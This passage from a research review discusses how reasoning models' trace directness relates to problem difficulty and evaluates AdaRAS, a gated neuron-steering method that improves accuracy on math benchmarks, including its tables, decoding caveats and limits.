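Models' paths looked less direct on hard problems because models write more on them. After adjusting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found the reverse in all three subjects, with paths on harder problems more direct than their length would predict. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and adjusted directness was 0.41 for six reasoning models and −0.04 for matched ordinary models. In mathematics, the corresponding medians were only 0.05 and −0.11.

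A steering rule based on the unadjusted measure might therefore respond to the trace's length rather than the problem's difficulty. A rule that worked for programming might also fail in mathematics, where the adjusted signal is much weaker. Probes on the prompt did not show the difference between reasoning and ordinary models in programming, so some information related to difficulty may become available only as the model writes. Traces with a stronger signal also contained more changes of strategy and more monitoring of uncertainty, but these correlations do not show which checks a model needs.

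### Steering only when failure is likely

A method could also predict whether the model will fail and steer only then. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdaRAS. Its steering direction comes from the difference between correct and incorrect traces on the same problems, so it is meant to make correct reasoning more likely, not to remove reflection.

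AdaRAS changes individual neurons, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes before it adds its output to the residual stream. For each neuron, Dong and colleagues averaged the activation over every token of a trace, then subtracted the average for incorrect traces from the average for correct ones. They chose the 50 neurons with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons, from those whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other. During generation, they multiply each chosen neuron's difference by a strength and add the result to its activation at every token.

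Dong and colleagues use a classifier on the model's activations on the prompt to decide whether to steer at all. On AIME, its AUC was 0.83, close to that of Vitenko's second probe. But this task suits a gate much better, because failures are common. In their training and validation data, the model failed on 41% of AIME samples, whereas only 0.5% of Vitenko's paragraph breaks came before a productive check.

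The table shows accuracy without and with AdaRAS and the number of additional problems solved. The third AIME set contains problems selected from the exam's 1983–2024 archive.

| Test | Problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3 → 89.1% (+10) | 92.7 → 93.9% (+16) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.8 → 86.4% (+8) | 90.0 → 91.2% (+6) |
| AMC 12 | 91 | 65.9 → 70.3% (+4) | 76.9 → 80.2% (+3) |
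| AIME archive | 150 | 47.3 → 52.7% (+8) | 68.7 → 76.7% (+12) |
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 47.8 → 60.9% (+3) | 56.5 → 60.9% (+1) |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 40.9 → 54.5% (+3) | 59.1 → 72.7% (+3) |

The gains look much larger on hard problems, partly because there are more errors to correct. For the smaller model, steering removed a net of about 6% of the errors on GSM8K, 11% on MATH-500 and 10% on the AIME archive. The 13-point gains on AIME 2024 and 2025 amount to three problems each. Removing "Let's think step by step" from the prompt had an effect of similar size, with the unsteered model solving four fewer problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025.

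The largest gains also depend on greedy decoding. For a version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically for reasoning, AdaRAS raised greedy accuracy from 56.5 to 65.2% on AIME 2024 and from 63.6 to 77.3% on AIME 2025. When Dong and colleagues used sampling and averaged four runs, accuracy rose only from 60.9 to 62.0% and from 75.0 to 76.1%. Sampling without AdaRAS achieved much of the improvement that AdaRAS gave under greedy decoding. AdaRAS may partly prevent failures that are specific to greedy decoding, although it left the average length of the smaller model's traces on the AIME archive almost unchanged.

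In one of the paper's examples, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, AdaRAS seems to add a check that the problem needs. The unsteered model finds a correct formula but lets a distance in it shrink to zero, and answers 80. The steered model takes into account that the corners must stay on the curve, finds the smallest distance this allows, and reaches the correct answer, 480.

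The transfer results are mainly from hard problems to easier ones. Dong and colleagues found that neurons selected on AIME worked better than neurons selected on the easier datasets, by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 point on MATH-500. They do not report the reverse test, steering the model on AIME with neurons selected on GSM8K.

The evidence for the gate itself is limited. Steering on every problem gave 13 correct answers on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025, compared with 14 and 12 with the gate. Dong and colleagues also added the gate to a different direction, taken from a probe's weights. The model then solved two more problems on AIME 2024 but two fewer on AIME 2025, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by one point.

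Comparing results with and without the gate shows that steering towards correctness can make right answers wrong. With greedy decoding and the same steering strength, each problem's gated result must match either its unsteered or its steered result. Gated steering added three correct answers on each AIME test, so steering must have corrected at least three wrong answers on each. But steering every problem produced a net gain of only two on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025, so it must also have made at least one right answer wrong on AIME 2024 and at least two on AIME 2025.
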